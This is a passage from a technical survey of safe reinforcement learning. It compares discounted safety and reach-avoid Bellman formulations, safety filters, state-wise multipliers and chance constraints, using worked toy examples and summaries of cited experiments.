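The discounted safety Bellman equation can classify a state as safe even when failure is unavoidable, because it averages the later failure with earlier positive margins. The simplest fix is to stop positive margins from offsetting a failure.

### Discounting the signed margin

Akametalu and colleagues avoided the most obvious way to discount a worst moment, which is to multiply the margin at step t by γ^t and take the lowest result over the run. For the best policy, this gives

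V(s) = min{ℓ(s), γ max V(s′)}.

An advantage of the method is that multiplying a margin by γ^t never changes its sign, so a run contains a negative term exactly when it enters the failure set, however late that happens. The update is also a contraction with factor γ, for the same reason as in the discounted safety Bellman equation.

In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in continuous time. They credit the value function to Choi and colleagues (2021), who described it with a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and add the Bellman equation that learning algorithms need. Each update covers a short interval and checks the discounted margin at several moments within it, so a collision that happens between two decisions still counts.

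On the icy ledge, where only spots 3 and 4 are safe, the values are:

| | Spot 0 | Spot 1 | Spot 2 | Spot 3 | Spot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted signed margin, γ = 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted signed margin, γ = 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted safety Bellman equation, γ = 0.7 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.32 | 3 | 4 |

Spot 2 now has a negative value even at γ = 0.7. But both safe spots have a value of 0, although one is a metre further from the rim.

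### Every safe state has the value zero

In any infinite-horizon problem with bounded margins, the discounted margins of a safe run shrink towards zero, so no state has a positive value. If the agent cannot avoid a failure of depth b after k steps, the value is −bγ^k.

When failure is permanent and has a margin of −1, V equals −F, where F is the smallest discounted failure probability that any policy achieves. V is therefore negative whenever F is above 0, whereas the discounted safety equation's value on the doomed chain, 1 − 2F, is negative only when F is above 0.5.

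Having no positive values also helps when transitions are random. The agent with a 10% chance of failing at the next step looked safe under the discounted safety equation, with a value near 0.8. With the signed margin, its value at γ = 0.99 is 0.99 × 0.1 × (−1) = −0.099. When there are finitely many states and actions, a value of zero means that the agent stays safe with probability 1.

El-Hajj and colleagues mostly discuss reaching a target. They obtain the avoidance problem by treating the failure set as the target and letting the agent try to stay out of it. They identify the states that cannot avoid the target by V ≤ 0 in one place and by V < 0 in another. Over an infinite horizon only V < 0 works, because V ≤ 0 holds everywhere and would classify every state as unable to avoid failure.

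A computed value has the same difficulty. If value iteration on the ledge starts from −5 everywhere, the estimate for spot 3 after k rounds is −5γ^k. This converges to the correct value, zero, but is negative after every round, so the designer has to use a cut-off slightly below zero.

Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value, and the designer marks a state as lost if its estimate is below −ε. This rule never marks a safe state as lost, but it is certain to catch a failure of depth 1 that is k steps away only if γ^k is above 2ε. With ε = 0.01, it is certain to catch such failures up to 37 steps away at γ = 0.9, 389 at γ = 0.99 and 3,910 at γ = 0.999.

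Raising γ extends this range only up to a point, because it also makes errors accumulate more. If the estimates violate the Bellman equation by up to 0.0001, their error can reach 0.0001/(1−γ). The guaranteed range is then 389 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,608 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9999 the error can reach 1, which is as large as the failure margin, so the test guarantees nothing.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second, turns at up to 1 radian per second and has to avoid a disc with a radius of half a metre. The boundary learned by a neural network closely matched that of an undiscounted grid solution. But because the car can turn this sharply, any collision it cannot avoid happens within about a second. At the discount rate they used, a failure one second away keeps over a third of its weight, so the test provides little evidence about distant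 failures. They also do not settle whether training converges, since fitting a network after each update can undo the contraction.

### Adding up the time spent in failure

Solanki and colleagues obtain the same sign with an ordinary discounted return. Let h(s) be zero outside the failure set and negative inside it. For an agent that tries to avoid failure,

V(s) = h(s) + γ max V(s′).

With finitely many states and actions, the value is zero if some policy avoids failure forever and negative if every policy leads to failure. The objective is a CMDP's safety cost with the sign reversed and the task reward left out, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used without changing its update. In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum, and the failure set must be open so that any run that enters it spends some time there.

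Unlike the signed margin, this value depends on how long the failure lasts. If the agent stays in the failure set forever at a cost of 1 per step, a failure k steps away contributes −γ^k/(1−γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 100 times as large as −γ^k. With Bellman errors of 0.0001, this raises the guaranteed range from 389 to 847 steps, though a network fitting larger values may also make larger errors. The range does not increase if the agent only clips an obstacle for a single step, because the value is still −γ^k.

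Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the zero level is "numerically degenerate", so they could not draw the boundary of the set from their values. They took the boundary from a standard reachability solver and confirmed that all the values inside it were negative.

Their main learning benchmark is a point whose acceleration is controlled to bring its position and speed into a small disc around zero. Compared with a grid solution, the network had a mean error of 0.0215 and a maximum error of 0.1006. The true values lie between −0.5 and 0, so the maximum error is about a fifth of the range. A state that needs 1.6 seconds to reach the disc has a value no lower than about −0.10, so an error of that size could bring its estimate to zero. Because the point can reach the disc from anywhere, the benchmark measures the accuracy of the values but not whether their sign separates states that can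 reach the disc from states that cannot.

Solanki and colleagues also found that a higher discount rate made the training error fall faster. They caution that it also changes the values being learned. A higher rate discounts distant failures even closer to zero.

### Arriving somewhere known to be safe

Small values are less dangerous when they represent success. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a safe-arrival value, which is 1 in a base set where a known controller can keep the system safe forever and 0 in the failure set. Elsewhere,

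A(s) = γ max A(s′).

A is γ^N if the agent needs at least N steps to reach the base set safely, and 0 if it cannot reach it safely. At γ = 0.99, a safe route of 1,000 steps has a value of 0.00004, so a cut-off large enough to filter out estimation errors would exclude a usable state. It would not admit lost states, whereas the same kind of cut-off on the signed margin does.

The drawback is a preference for early arrival. In a deterministic system this preference can be useful, because a policy that takes the fewest steps from every state also meets any given time limit from as many states as possible. The paper relies on this because its method simulates a backup policy for a fixed time and treats a state as safe only if the simulation reaches the base set without a failure. The simulation proves safety, so the learned value does not have to be accurate.

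With random transitions, the same preference for fast arrival can favour a risky route over a safe one. At γ = 0.99, a route that always arrives safely after 100 steps has a value of 0.37, while a route that arrives after 10 steps half the time and otherwise fails has a value of 0.45. Even in a deterministic system, the value does not depend on how close a route comes to the failure set, so the fastest route may leave little room for errors in the model.

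In a simulated lane-keeping task, the learned backup policy could bring the vehicle to the base set within the time limit from over 40% more states than a hand-designed policy could. With a longer limit, it covered 98% of the safe set that a grid method found for a speed of 5 metres per second. For a simulated drone flying a loop under a ceiling, the learned policy recovered from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. The gain was largest near the ceiling, where the share rose from 36% to 69%.

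### A smoother reach-avoid value

A designer who wants to keep information about distances can discount both margins of a reach-avoid problem. With m positive inside the target and negative outside, as before, the equation is

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max{m(s), γ max V(s′)}}.

A robot that is k safe steps from the target, with margins of ±1, has a value of γ^k under the present formulation. The earlier reach-avoid equation gives 2γ^k − 1, which is negative for long routes. In the present formulation, the value is positive wherever safe arrival is possible. It is zero if the agent cannot arrive safely but can avoid failure forever, and negative if it must fail without arriving first, at least in a finite deterministic system.

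This value can also be Lipschitz continuous, which means that it differs between two states by at most a constant K times the distance between them. If the exact value is v > 0 at one state, it is then positive at every state closer than v/K, so a single check can cover a whole neighbourhood. This does not work for an indicator such as the safe-arrival value, because it jumps at the edge of the base set.

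This holds over an infinite horizon only if the discount is strong enough. If the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states by up to 1.05 per step, smooth margins guarantee a Lipschitz value when γ is at most 1/1.05, or about 0.952. El-Hajj and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for the signed margin in continuous time. At γ = 0.952, a target 100 steps away contributes less than 0.01 to the value, so the discounting that guarantees smoothness also makes distant outcomes harder to detect.

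*Certifiable Reachability Learning*, by a different Li and colleagues, applies this approach to reach-avoid problems. According to Solanki and colleagues, the method combines a Lipschitz continuous value and a contraction with a separate certification step after learning. Certification matters because the Bellman equation guarantees the sign of the exact solution, but a network's estimate may not have the same sign.

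### Labels that do not fade with distance

The binary Bellman equation of Castellano and Min avoids small numbers by giving up the discount. For states in a deterministic system, it can be written as

B(s) = 1 in the failure set, and B(s) = min B(s′) otherwise,

where B can only be 0 or 1 and the minimum is over actions. A label of 1 means that the state is lost. It is the same whether the failure is one step away or 10,000.

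The update is not a contraction, and on the icy ledge the equation has two solutions. The correct one labels spots 3 and 4 as safe (0), while the spurious one labels every spot as lost (1), which satisfies the equation because every successor is also labeled 1. If the designer knows that a robot can stand on spot 4 forever and fixes its label at 0, the label of spot 3 must also be 0, and only the correct solution remains.

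One known safe state does not always determine the whole safe set. If the ledge had another safe area from which the robot could not reach spot 4, a solution could still mark that area as lost, which would be needlessly cautious but not dangerous. Castellano and Min therefore use data known to be safe to exclude the spurious solution.

Binary labels also tolerate larger errors at each update. If an estimate is within 0.5 of the correct label, rounding removes the error, so it cannot accumulate over a long chain. But a wrong label can persist. If spots 3 and 4 both start at 1 and the designer fixes neither, further updates never correct them.

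### Looking further along the run

λ-Reachability keeps a contraction but makes it depend less on discounting the margin. In this method, Chen and colleagues estimate the safety value of a fixed policy, so a state counts as safe only if that policy keeps it safe. They first draw a random number of steps n, with

P(n = k) = (1−λ)λ^(k−1) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

They then take the lowest margin observed in the current state and the following n − 1 states. With probability δ^n, they also compare it with the current estimate V(s_n), the value of the state n steps ahead. Otherwise they ignore that estimate. With margins that are positive when safe, the training target is

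y = min{ℓ(s₀), …, ℓ(s_(n−1)), V(s_n)} with probability δ^n,
y = min{ℓ(s₀), …, ℓ(s_(n−1))} otherwise,

and V(s₀) is the expected value of y.

The parameter λ determines how much of the run the agent observes before it relies on an estimate. The agent observes 1/(1−λ) steps on average, or 100 at λ = 0.99. The parameter δ controls how often it uses the estimate. If λ = 0, every target uses one step, and the equation becomes the discounted safety Bellman equation with γ = δ. If δ = 0, V is exactly the expected worst margin up to a geometric horizon with continuation probability λ, which the discounted safety equation only approximates.

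Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction if λ and δ are below 1. The factor is the average of δ^n, which works out as

(1−λ)δ/(1−λδ).

At λ = δ = 0.99, this is about 0.50, so each exact update halves the largest error, while the one-step equation with γ = 0.99 removes only 1% of it. They also prove that, for a deterministic run, V tends to the undiscounted safety value as λ tends to 1 while δ stays fixed. Raising λ therefore reduces the bias and speeds up convergence, but it requires longer runs of data and makes the targets vary more from one sample to the next.

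At any λ below 1, some bias remains. On the doomed chain with margins of ±1, the chance that the target takes the failure into account when it is k steps away is

λ^k + (1−λ)(δλ^(k−1) + δ²λ^(k−2) + … + δ^k).

The value is negative only if this chance is above one half. At λ = δ = 0.99, lost states look safe if they are at least 167 steps from failure, compared with 69 for the one-step equation at γ = 0.99. Raising only λ, to 0.999, increases this distance to about 800 steps.

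In a random system, the limit is the expected worst margin. That expectation is still 0.8 for the agent with a 10% chance of failing, so a positive value does not establish almost-sure safety there.

### What the humanoid tests measured

Chen and colleagues compared the method with the one-step baseline on a simulated humanoid that walked on flat ground, crossed rough terrain or avoided balls thrown at it. They measured how early each value turned unsafe, as a fraction of the time from the start of the episode to the failure, and how often it classified a state as safe when a failure followed.

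| Task | Warning time, λ = 0.99 | Warning time, one-step | Missed, λ = 0.99 | Missed, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 99.98% | 22% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Rough terrain | 98% | 22% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Thrown balls | 99% | 23% | 6.1% | 60% |

These differences are large, but most of the gap on flat ground probably comes from faster learning, not from a smaller bias in the exact values. Two other settings tested, λ = 0.5 with δ = 0.99 and λ = 0.99 with δ = 0.5, support this explanation. The exact value on the doomed chain first goes wrong at 70 steps in both, and the margins in this task are close to the chain's, at 1 for a robot standing upright and −1 for one lying flat. Yet the first setting, with a contraction factor of 0.98, gave 57% of the possible warning time, while the second, with a factor of 0.01, gave 82%.

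The training schedule supports the same conclusion. The networks trained for 2,000 steps, and every tenth step moved the target network, which supplies the estimates, 5% of the way towards the latest version. These 200 updates amount to roughly ten full replacements. With one-step targets, information about a failure moves back about one time step per replacement, so the baseline had little chance to learn about failures much more than ten steps ahead. Longer training might have narrowed the gap considerably.

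On a real humanoid, λ = 0.99 gave 81% of the possible warning time when people pushed the robot and 74% when they threw balls at it, compared with 62% and 14% for the baseline. λ = 0.5 did slightly better for the pushes, with 84%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings make the distant future harder to predict, and recommend choosing λ so that the average number of steps matches the usual time to failure. The hardware comparison is less direct than the simulated one because the training objective for λ-Reachability had extra terms, including one that penalised wrong safety labels.

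All these tests used finite runs. If an episode ended with the robot in a safe state, Chen and colleagues assumed that it would have stayed safe forever. Such an episode therefore counts as safe in the training data and in the evaluation, even if the policy would have made the robot fall an hour later. Chen and colleagues also capped n at 200 steps, and they acknowledge that both the cap and the labels can introduce bias.

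## Learning a rewarding policy under a safety value

A delivery robot that never moves may have a high safety value but deliver no parcels. A useful agent has to earn reward while keeping its safety value nonnegative. An expected-cost budget averages over starting states and runs, whereas a safety value lets the designer impose the safety requirement separately in every state.

### Allowed actions and two discount factors

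Let Q_safe(s, a) be the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. In a finite system without randomness, call an action allowed if this value is positive. Every safe state has at least one allowed action, and each allowed action leads to another safe state, so an agent that takes only allowed actions never fails. Its best return satisfies

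V(s) = max [r(s, a) + γ_r V(s′)], with the maximum over allowed actions.

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with some actions removed. The safety value affects it only by determining which actions are allowed, so the safety discount γ_h need not equal the reward discount γ_r. On the two-track ledge, a designer who rules out any possible fall removes the outer track, and the robot then keeps to the inner track whether γ_r is 0.9 or 0.999. The reward discount sets how much weight later parcels get, while γ_h determines how far ahead a failure can be and still noticeably affect the safety value.

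In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) discount rewards by 0.99 or 0.995 and safety by 0.999 on three simulated aircraft tasks. The effective horizon is therefore 100 or 200 steps for reward and 1,000 steps for safety.

### A multiplier for every state

Early methods did not list the allowed actions. They extended the Lagrange multiplier of the CMDP, which needs only one multiplier because a single budget covers all starting states. With one constraint per state, the algorithm needs a function λ(s) ≥ 0, and it maximises the average over states of

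V_r(s) + λ(s) V_safe(s),

where V_r and V_safe are the current policy's return and safety value. The multiplier λ(s) rises while V_safe(s) is negative and falls towards zero while it is positive. If every robot at one depot falls, perfect safety at the other depots no longer makes up for it, because the states at that depot have their own multipliers.

Ma and colleagues introduced state-wise multipliers in 2021, and Yu and colleagues combined them with the discounted safety value in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In lost states, no policy can make V_safe positive, so the multiplier would grow forever. Yu and colleagues therefore have the agent maximise reward under the constraint only in safe states. In lost states, it ignores reward and minimises its worst constraint violation. For example, the car 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s cannot avoid the crash, but full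 braking halves the impact speed.

Learned multipliers can fail badly. When Li and colleagues reran this method on a simulated runner with a speed limit, the multiplier fell to about zero in two of five training runs, and the policies from those runs broke the limit at almost every step.

In a random environment, the sign of the safety value is also a poor test of whether safety is lost, because an agent with a 10% chance of failing at the next step can still have a clearly positive value. Ganai, Gong and colleagues addressed this in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by estimating the probability p(s) that the current policy will ever enter the failure set. They weight the reward objective by 1 − p(s) and the objective of reducing violations by p(s), so the emphasis shifts gradually from one to the other. Without a discount, p satisfies the recursion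 for the discounted failure probability F with γ = 1, which has false solutions as well as the true one.

In the reruns by Li and colleagues, this method averaged 8.4 speeding steps per 1,000 on each of two tasks, well below the limit of 25. It needed ten million training steps, compared with one million for the other methods. Its reward on the runner was 447 after one million steps and 2,323 at the end of training.

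### Safe actions on both sides of an obstacle

A car heading for an obstacle may be able to pass it on the left or right but not drive straight on. Most of the earlier methods use a Gaussian policy, which has one most probable action. If the policy covers both safe options, its most probable action lies between them, where the obstacle is.

*Safe Score Matching* replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action, refines it in five steps, and can keep both routes. During training, a learned safety value determines the direction of refinement. In a state that looks safe, the policy learns to move towards higher reward among the actions that the safety value allows. In a state where a violation looks unavoidable, it learns to move towards a less severe one. The method has no multiplier to adjust. Li and colleagues prove which distribution of actions each update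 should aim for if the values are fixed. They describe the recovery rule as a bias towards milder violations, not a guarantee of recovery.

With continuous actions, the algorithm cannot check every action when judging whether a state is safe. It checks eight, one drawn from the policy and seven random variations of it. For a fixed estimate of Q_safe, this is conservative, because missing a safe action can only make a safe state look unsafe. With eight candidates, a simulated quadrotor violated its limits in 2.2% of 500 test episodes. With 32, it had no violations, but its average final distance from the target rose from 0.32 to 0.45. The effect of using more candidates was irregular when the variations were smaller or larger.

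On the speed-limit tasks, where both discounts were 0.99, the method averaged 0.0 speeding steps per episode on the runner and 0.5 on a swimmer. Two methods trained to keep the expected number within 25 averaged 28 and 42 on the runner. On the swimmer, the new method sped less than it had to, but two other methods stayed within 25 and earned more reward (49 and 75, compared with 45). On the aircraft tasks, the new method had the best or nearly the best task performance. When it predicted that a state was safe, it was right more often than the other methods on two of the three tasks. On the third, a quadrotor following a circle close to its altitude limits, the method of Ganai, Gong and colleagues was right more often and also declared more states safe.

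### Overriding an action

A designer can also train the task policy without regard for safety and correct its actions while it runs. A least-restrictive safety filter lets the task policy act as long as Q_safe of its chosen action is not negative. Otherwise, the filter replaces that action with the one that has the highest Q_safe. If the values are exact and undiscounted, the agent never leaves the safe set.

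With discounted values, the filter can approve a fatal action even where it would recognise the resulting state as lost. On the icy ledge, a robot on spot 3 can stand still, but if it steps to spot 2 it will slide off. At γ = 0.85, the discounted safety value of spot 2 is −0.30. The value of stepping there is

0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × (−0.30) ≈ 0.20,

because the equation averages in the comfortable margin at spot 3. A filter that checks the action's value lets the robot step onto the ice, and one that checks the value of the next state stops it. The two tests disagree for any γ between about 0.78 and 0.88. Checking the next state requires a model of what the action will do.

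Overrides can also leave a robot with less reward than it could have earned safely. Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors, both safe to enter. The left one has a parcel worth 10 beyond the rim and another worth 1 within safe reach, and the right one has a parcel worth 5. A task policy trained without regard to safety goes left for the 10. The filter allows this but blocks the last step over the rim, so the robot gets 1 instead of 5. This happens because the task value ranks safe actions by what the robot could earn if the filter never intervened later.

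### Using the safety value as a ceiling

Rao and colleagues avoid this problem by putting both objectives into a single value, so that the ranking of early actions takes later restrictions into account. Leaving out disturbances, their equation is

Q(s, a) = (1−γ) min{r(s, a), ℓ(s)} + γ min{r(s, a) + E[max Q(s′, a′)], Q_safe(s, a)}.

Here Q_safe is the safety value of the policy being learned, and it caps the task value. If the cap has no effect and r is below ℓ, the equation reduces to the ordinary r + γE[max Q(s′, a′)]. If an action leads to failure and Q_safe is sufficiently negative, the action's joint value is negative, whatever its reward. Rewards are never negative, so safe actions have values of at least zero and the agent prefers them.

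The ceiling must not interfere with safe behaviour, so the designer multiplies all margins by a large number K. A sufficient size is

K = (2−γ)R / ((1−γ)δ),

where R is the largest reward and δ is the lowest safety value, before scaling, that any of the safe policies has in a safe state. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this gives 10,100. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite K is certain to be enough.

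A small experiment shows how much K matters. In it, a point on a line must stay within 1 unit of the centre but earns more reward the closer it gets to a target at 1.2. Rao and colleagues computed all values exactly on a grid of 60,379 states and compared each policy's return with the best return any safe policy can achieve.

| Policy | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed action with the highest unconstrained task value | 0.30 | 0.51 |
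| Allowed action closest to the task policy's choice | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Least-restrictive filter | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

None of the policies left the permitted range. The joint value found the best safe policy at the largest K, but at half that K it did worse on average than all three overrides. When the allowed actions are known in advance, as they were here, ordinary value iteration over those actions also finds the best policy, without K.

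Rao and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, learning converges to the best safe return, with a policy that stays in the safe set forever under every disturbance in the model. The safety value must be learned much faster than the joint value, because a small change in the joint value can switch the policy abruptly. Learning must also come close enough to values whose policy is already safe. The theorem does not cover accidents during exploration.

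The guarantee of permanent safety assumes that any action that could lead out of the safe set has a safety value below zero by some fixed amount, under every policy that learning might consider. A discounted safety value does not always have this property, since it can be positive when an unavoidable failure is distant or an immediate one is unlikely. The guarantee therefore applies only to problems where discounting and averaging do not change the sign of that action's safety value.

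The theory uses one γ, but the experiments with neural networks use a task discount of 0.99 and a safety discount that rises from 0.85 to 0.99 during training. The team tested simulated walkers, runners and a balancing pole in 11 environments while an adversary pushed them, with 1,500 episodes per environment. The highest average was 0.03 violations per episode, on a one-legged hopper. On that task the agent received a reward of 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a least-restrictive filter, which had no violations. The team chose K by trial and error, between 200 and 1,200, because larger values could make training unstable.

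### A lower bound on the chance of success

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, allow some probability of failure. Their agent has to reach a target without entering the failure set, with probability at least p, and keep its discounted cost as low as possible. For a fixed policy, they use the smoother reach-avoid equation with an average over next states (and with the signs reversed):

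V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max{m(s), γE[V(s′)]}}.

The safety margin ℓ is −M in the failure set and M elsewhere. The target margin m is M in the target and negative elsewhere. Its negative values can vary with distance, which can give the agent feedback before it first succeeds. Pan and colleagues prove that if V(s) is positive, the probability of success from s is at least V(s)/M. They call this bound a reach-avoid probability certificate.

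Discounting makes the certificate conservative, as it does the safe-arrival value. At the γ of 0.99 used by Pan and colleagues, a certain success after 100 steps counts as 0.37. With p = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, no route longer than 68 steps can qualify. To correct this, they divide the estimate by φ, the average of γ^N over successful runs, where N is the number of steps to the target. For the 100-step route, φ is also 0.37, so the corrected estimate is 1.

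They do not treat the corrected estimate as a certificate, although it would be one if the values were exact. Wherever V is positive outside the target, it equals γE[V(s′)], so V/M is at most the average of γ^N over all runs, counting unsuccessful runs as zero. That average is φ times the probability of success, so dividing V/M by φ gives a number no larger than the true probability.

A neural network trained on successful runs estimates φ, which is tiny for long routes, so a small error can change the test result. Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time, always in 300 steps. Then φ is 0.049 and V/M is at most 0.0196. If V/M reaches that maximum and the network estimates φ as 0.03, the corrected estimate is 65% instead of 40%, and the policy passes the test at p = 0.5 when it should fail.

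The learning algorithm lowers cost in states that pass the corrected test and raises the chance of success in the others. Its convergence theorem concerns local optima of this approximate objective, so it does not guarantee a success probability of p. In tests with 10% random noise in the actions, a simulated hopper reached its target in 94% of runs and a runner in 80%. With a simpler equation that gives no feedback before the target is reached, the rates were 32% for the hopper and 44% for the runner. Changing p between 0.1 and 0.7 had little effect on the hopper's results, and above 0.8 the cost rose sharply for a small gain in success. In practice, p therefore works more like a tuning parameter than a probability limit.

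### Limiting the lifetime probability of failure

The original chance constraint, which requires the probability of ever failing to be at most δ, has no discount. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, combine it with a discounted running cost, for any γ between 0 and 1. Like Wagener and colleagues, they assign a cost of 1 to the first violation only, but they do not discount it, so its expected total is the probability of ever failing. The state has to record whether the agent has already failed, to distinguish a first violation from a later one.

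The state must also encode the time step. The running cost at step t has weight γ^t, while a failure always counts in full, so the best trade-off between them changes over time. Cordiano and colleagues add γ^t to the state so that the policy can depend on it.

In the ledge problem, for example, let λ be an undiscounted penalty for ever falling, and let rewards be discounted by γ = 0.99. Replacing an inner step with an outer one at step t raises the expected return by 0.005γ^t and adds 0.01 to the chance of falling, so it is worthwhile as long as 0.005γ^t exceeds 0.01λ. With λ = 0.478, this holds for steps 0 to 4. The result is the familiar policy of taking five outer steps and then following the inner track, with a lifetime risk of falling of 4.9%.

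At least one policy must meet the constraint, so its hazards must have a finite sum. Cordiano and colleagues show that this is possible even when disturbances have no upper limit, provided they fade as the system settles. Suppose the expected squared distance from a resting point shrinks by 10% per step and failure means being at least 1 metre away. Applying Markov's inequality at each step and summing shows that the chance of ever failing is at most ten times the square of the starting distance in metres. A system that starts within 7 centimetres of the resting point therefore meets the constraint with δ = 0.05.

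A Lagrange multiplier provably gives the optimal constrained cost if some policy has a risk strictly below δ. The multiplier depends on the starting state but stays fixed during the run, and it grows without limit for starting states from which no policy can meet the constraint. For a given multiplier, value iteration starts from zero and its estimates rise towards the true cost. Because the failure term is undiscounted, there is no contraction to bound the rate of convergence.

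Cordiano and colleagues also state that the procedure ends with a deterministic policy that is feasible and optimal. Their proof requires the risks of successive policies to converge, which does not always happen. On the ledge with δ = 0.05, the multiplier settles at about 0.4755, where five and six outer steps are equally good. Slightly below that value, the best policy takes six outer steps and has a risk of 5.9%. Slightly above it, the best policy takes five and has a risk of 4.9%. The policies therefore keep alternating as the multiplier converges, and the optimal policy takes the sixth step with a probability of about 10%. A designer can keep the five-step policy, which is feasible and loses almost no reward.

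For continuous states, a neural network approximates the value over a range of starting states and multipliers before the system operates. In a numerical example, Cordiano and colleagues report that this method performs better and needs less computation than predictive control, which replans at every step.

### When the safety value is a neural network

The proofs above apply to exact or fixed values. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of staying in the safe set no longer strictly holds when a network approximates the values.

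Li and colleagues prove that if the error of Q_safe is known to be at most ε everywhere, an agent that requires an estimate of at least ε, instead of zero, never accepts an unsafe state or action. With a threshold of zero, the agent can accept unsafe states or actions only if their true value is between −ε and 0. Li and colleagues keep the threshold at zero in their experiments and note that nobody knows in general how to establish ε for a value learned during training.

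In this result, ε is the distance from the undiscounted value, so it must include the error caused by discounting, which also occurs away from the boundary. With margins of ±1 and γ = 0.999, a state 1,000 steps from certain failure has an exact discounted value of 0.26 and a true value of −1, an error of 1.26. Exact discounted values never exceed 1, so no estimate of one can reach a threshold that high, and the agent would have to reject every state.

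An agent that maximises reward tends to find the safety network's errors. If the network wrongly classifies one unsafe shortcut as safe, the agent will learn to prefer it to a hundred safe detours.

Researchers usually check a safety value by starting the agent in many states, predicting from the value which are safe, and running the policy. Li and colleagues report the false-safe rate, the share of states predicted safe from which a violation followed. Their aircraft episodes last 360, 500 or 640 steps. At their safety discount of 0.999, an exact value with margins of ±1 wrongly predicts safety only when the failure is at least 693 steps away, so the episode would end before the failure and the test would record the prediction as correct. Li and colleagues also evaluated every method on these tasks at its best checkpoint, which can make results look better than they would on a fresh set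 of episodes.

A policy with no violations in testing can still carry considerable risk over longer runs. Rao and colleagues tested each of five trained policies for 300 episodes, which is just enough to show with 95% confidence that a policy without violations fails in at most 1% of episodes. If the risk is the same at every step, a 1% chance of failure per 1,000-step episode becomes a 63% chance over 100,000 steps.

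Statistical calibration can bound how often the safety value mistakes a failing state for a safe one. Suppose an engineer collects 199 starting states from which the policy failed during a test, sorts them by estimated safety value, and uses the 190th smallest value as the new threshold. Another failing state from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, however inaccurate the network is. If the network separates safe states from failing ones poorly, the threshold will be high and the agent will also reject many safe states.

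The 5% is an average over the starting states in the test, so the error rate in one dangerous region can be much higher. It also excludes failures that would happen after a test run ends. If the agent uses the new threshold to choose its actions, it will visit different states from those in the test, and the engineer has to collect new runs and calibrate again.

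## One decision problem under each formulation

Suppose a designer has to choose one of four policies for a delivery robot to follow for the whole run. A robot that fails stays in the failure set and receives no further reward, as in the setting of Wagener and colleagues.

Policy A runs along the rim of a ledge and earns 1 per step, with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step. Policy B earns 0.9 per step but starts by jumping a gap, with a 2% chance of failing at step 1 and no risk afterwards. Policy C earns 1.2 per step on a shelf that is certain to collapse at step 300. Policy D earns 0.5 per step on an inner track and never fails.

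At γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected discounted returns are 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 91.0 for A, 0.9 × (1 + 0.98 × 99) = 88.2 for B, 1.2 × (1 − 0.99^300)/0.01 = 114.1 for C, and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for D.

In B's return, the 1 is the reward at step 0, which the robot always receives, and the 99 is the discounted number of steps after that.

| Policy | Discounted return | Discounted failure probability F | Chance of ever failing |
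|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0 | 0.090 | 1 |
| B | 88.2 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| C | 114.1 | 0.049 | 1 |
| D | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

### Limits on the probability of failure

If the designer requires F to be at most 0.05, policies B, C and D qualify, and C has the highest return of the three. The limit excludes only A, which has a lower return and a higher F than C, so the designer would have chosen C even without a safety constraint.

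The survival constraint of Milosevic and colleagues gives the same result at a required level of 0.95, because C survives to the geometric horizon with probability 0.951.

A small F does guarantee something about C. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter with a reward of 1 per safe step and −1/(1−γ) on failure. The filter's value is then (1 − 2F)/(1−γ), and the paper derives from it a lower bound on the expected time to failure, which simplifies to

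E[τ] ≥ ln F / ln γ.

With F at most 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the robot lasts at least 298 steps on average. C exceeds this minimum by two steps. When the bound is calculated from each policy's own F, it is exact for C because C's failure time is fixed. It is 240 steps for A, whose true mean is 1,000, and 390 for B, whose true mean is infinite.

The result also depends on when the designer applies the limit. For a robot committed to C, F rises as the collapse approaches and passes 0.05 at step 2, when 298 steps remain, so a limit applied at every step would reject C almost immediately. Li and colleagues check their safety estimate at every step, but the estimate assumes that their safety-trained policy takes over after each action. Their check would let C continue if that policy could still get the robot off the shelf.

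An undiscounted limit of 0.05 on the probability of ever failing excludes A and C. The best remaining policy is B, with a return of 88.2. Because failure is permanent here, the probability of being in the failure set at step t equals the probability of having failed by then. The designer can therefore impose the same requirement by limiting this probability to 0.05 at every step.

If the designer can randomise once at the start, choosing C with probability 3.1% and B otherwise brings the lifetime risk to the undiscounted limit of 5% and raises the return slightly, to 89.0.

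Almost-sure safety leaves only D. So does worst-case reachability without discounting, provided that the model counts B's fall as possible.

The designer could also replace the discounted objective with the average reward per stage, which Georgiev and colleagues mention as an alternative that stays bounded over an infinite horizon. The long-run averages are 0 for A and C, 0.882 for B and 0.5 for D. B comes first without any safety constraint, because a robot that fails loses all future reward over an infinite horizon. However, this objective would not rule out a policy that earned 10 per step and failed at step 1 half the time.

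### Penalties

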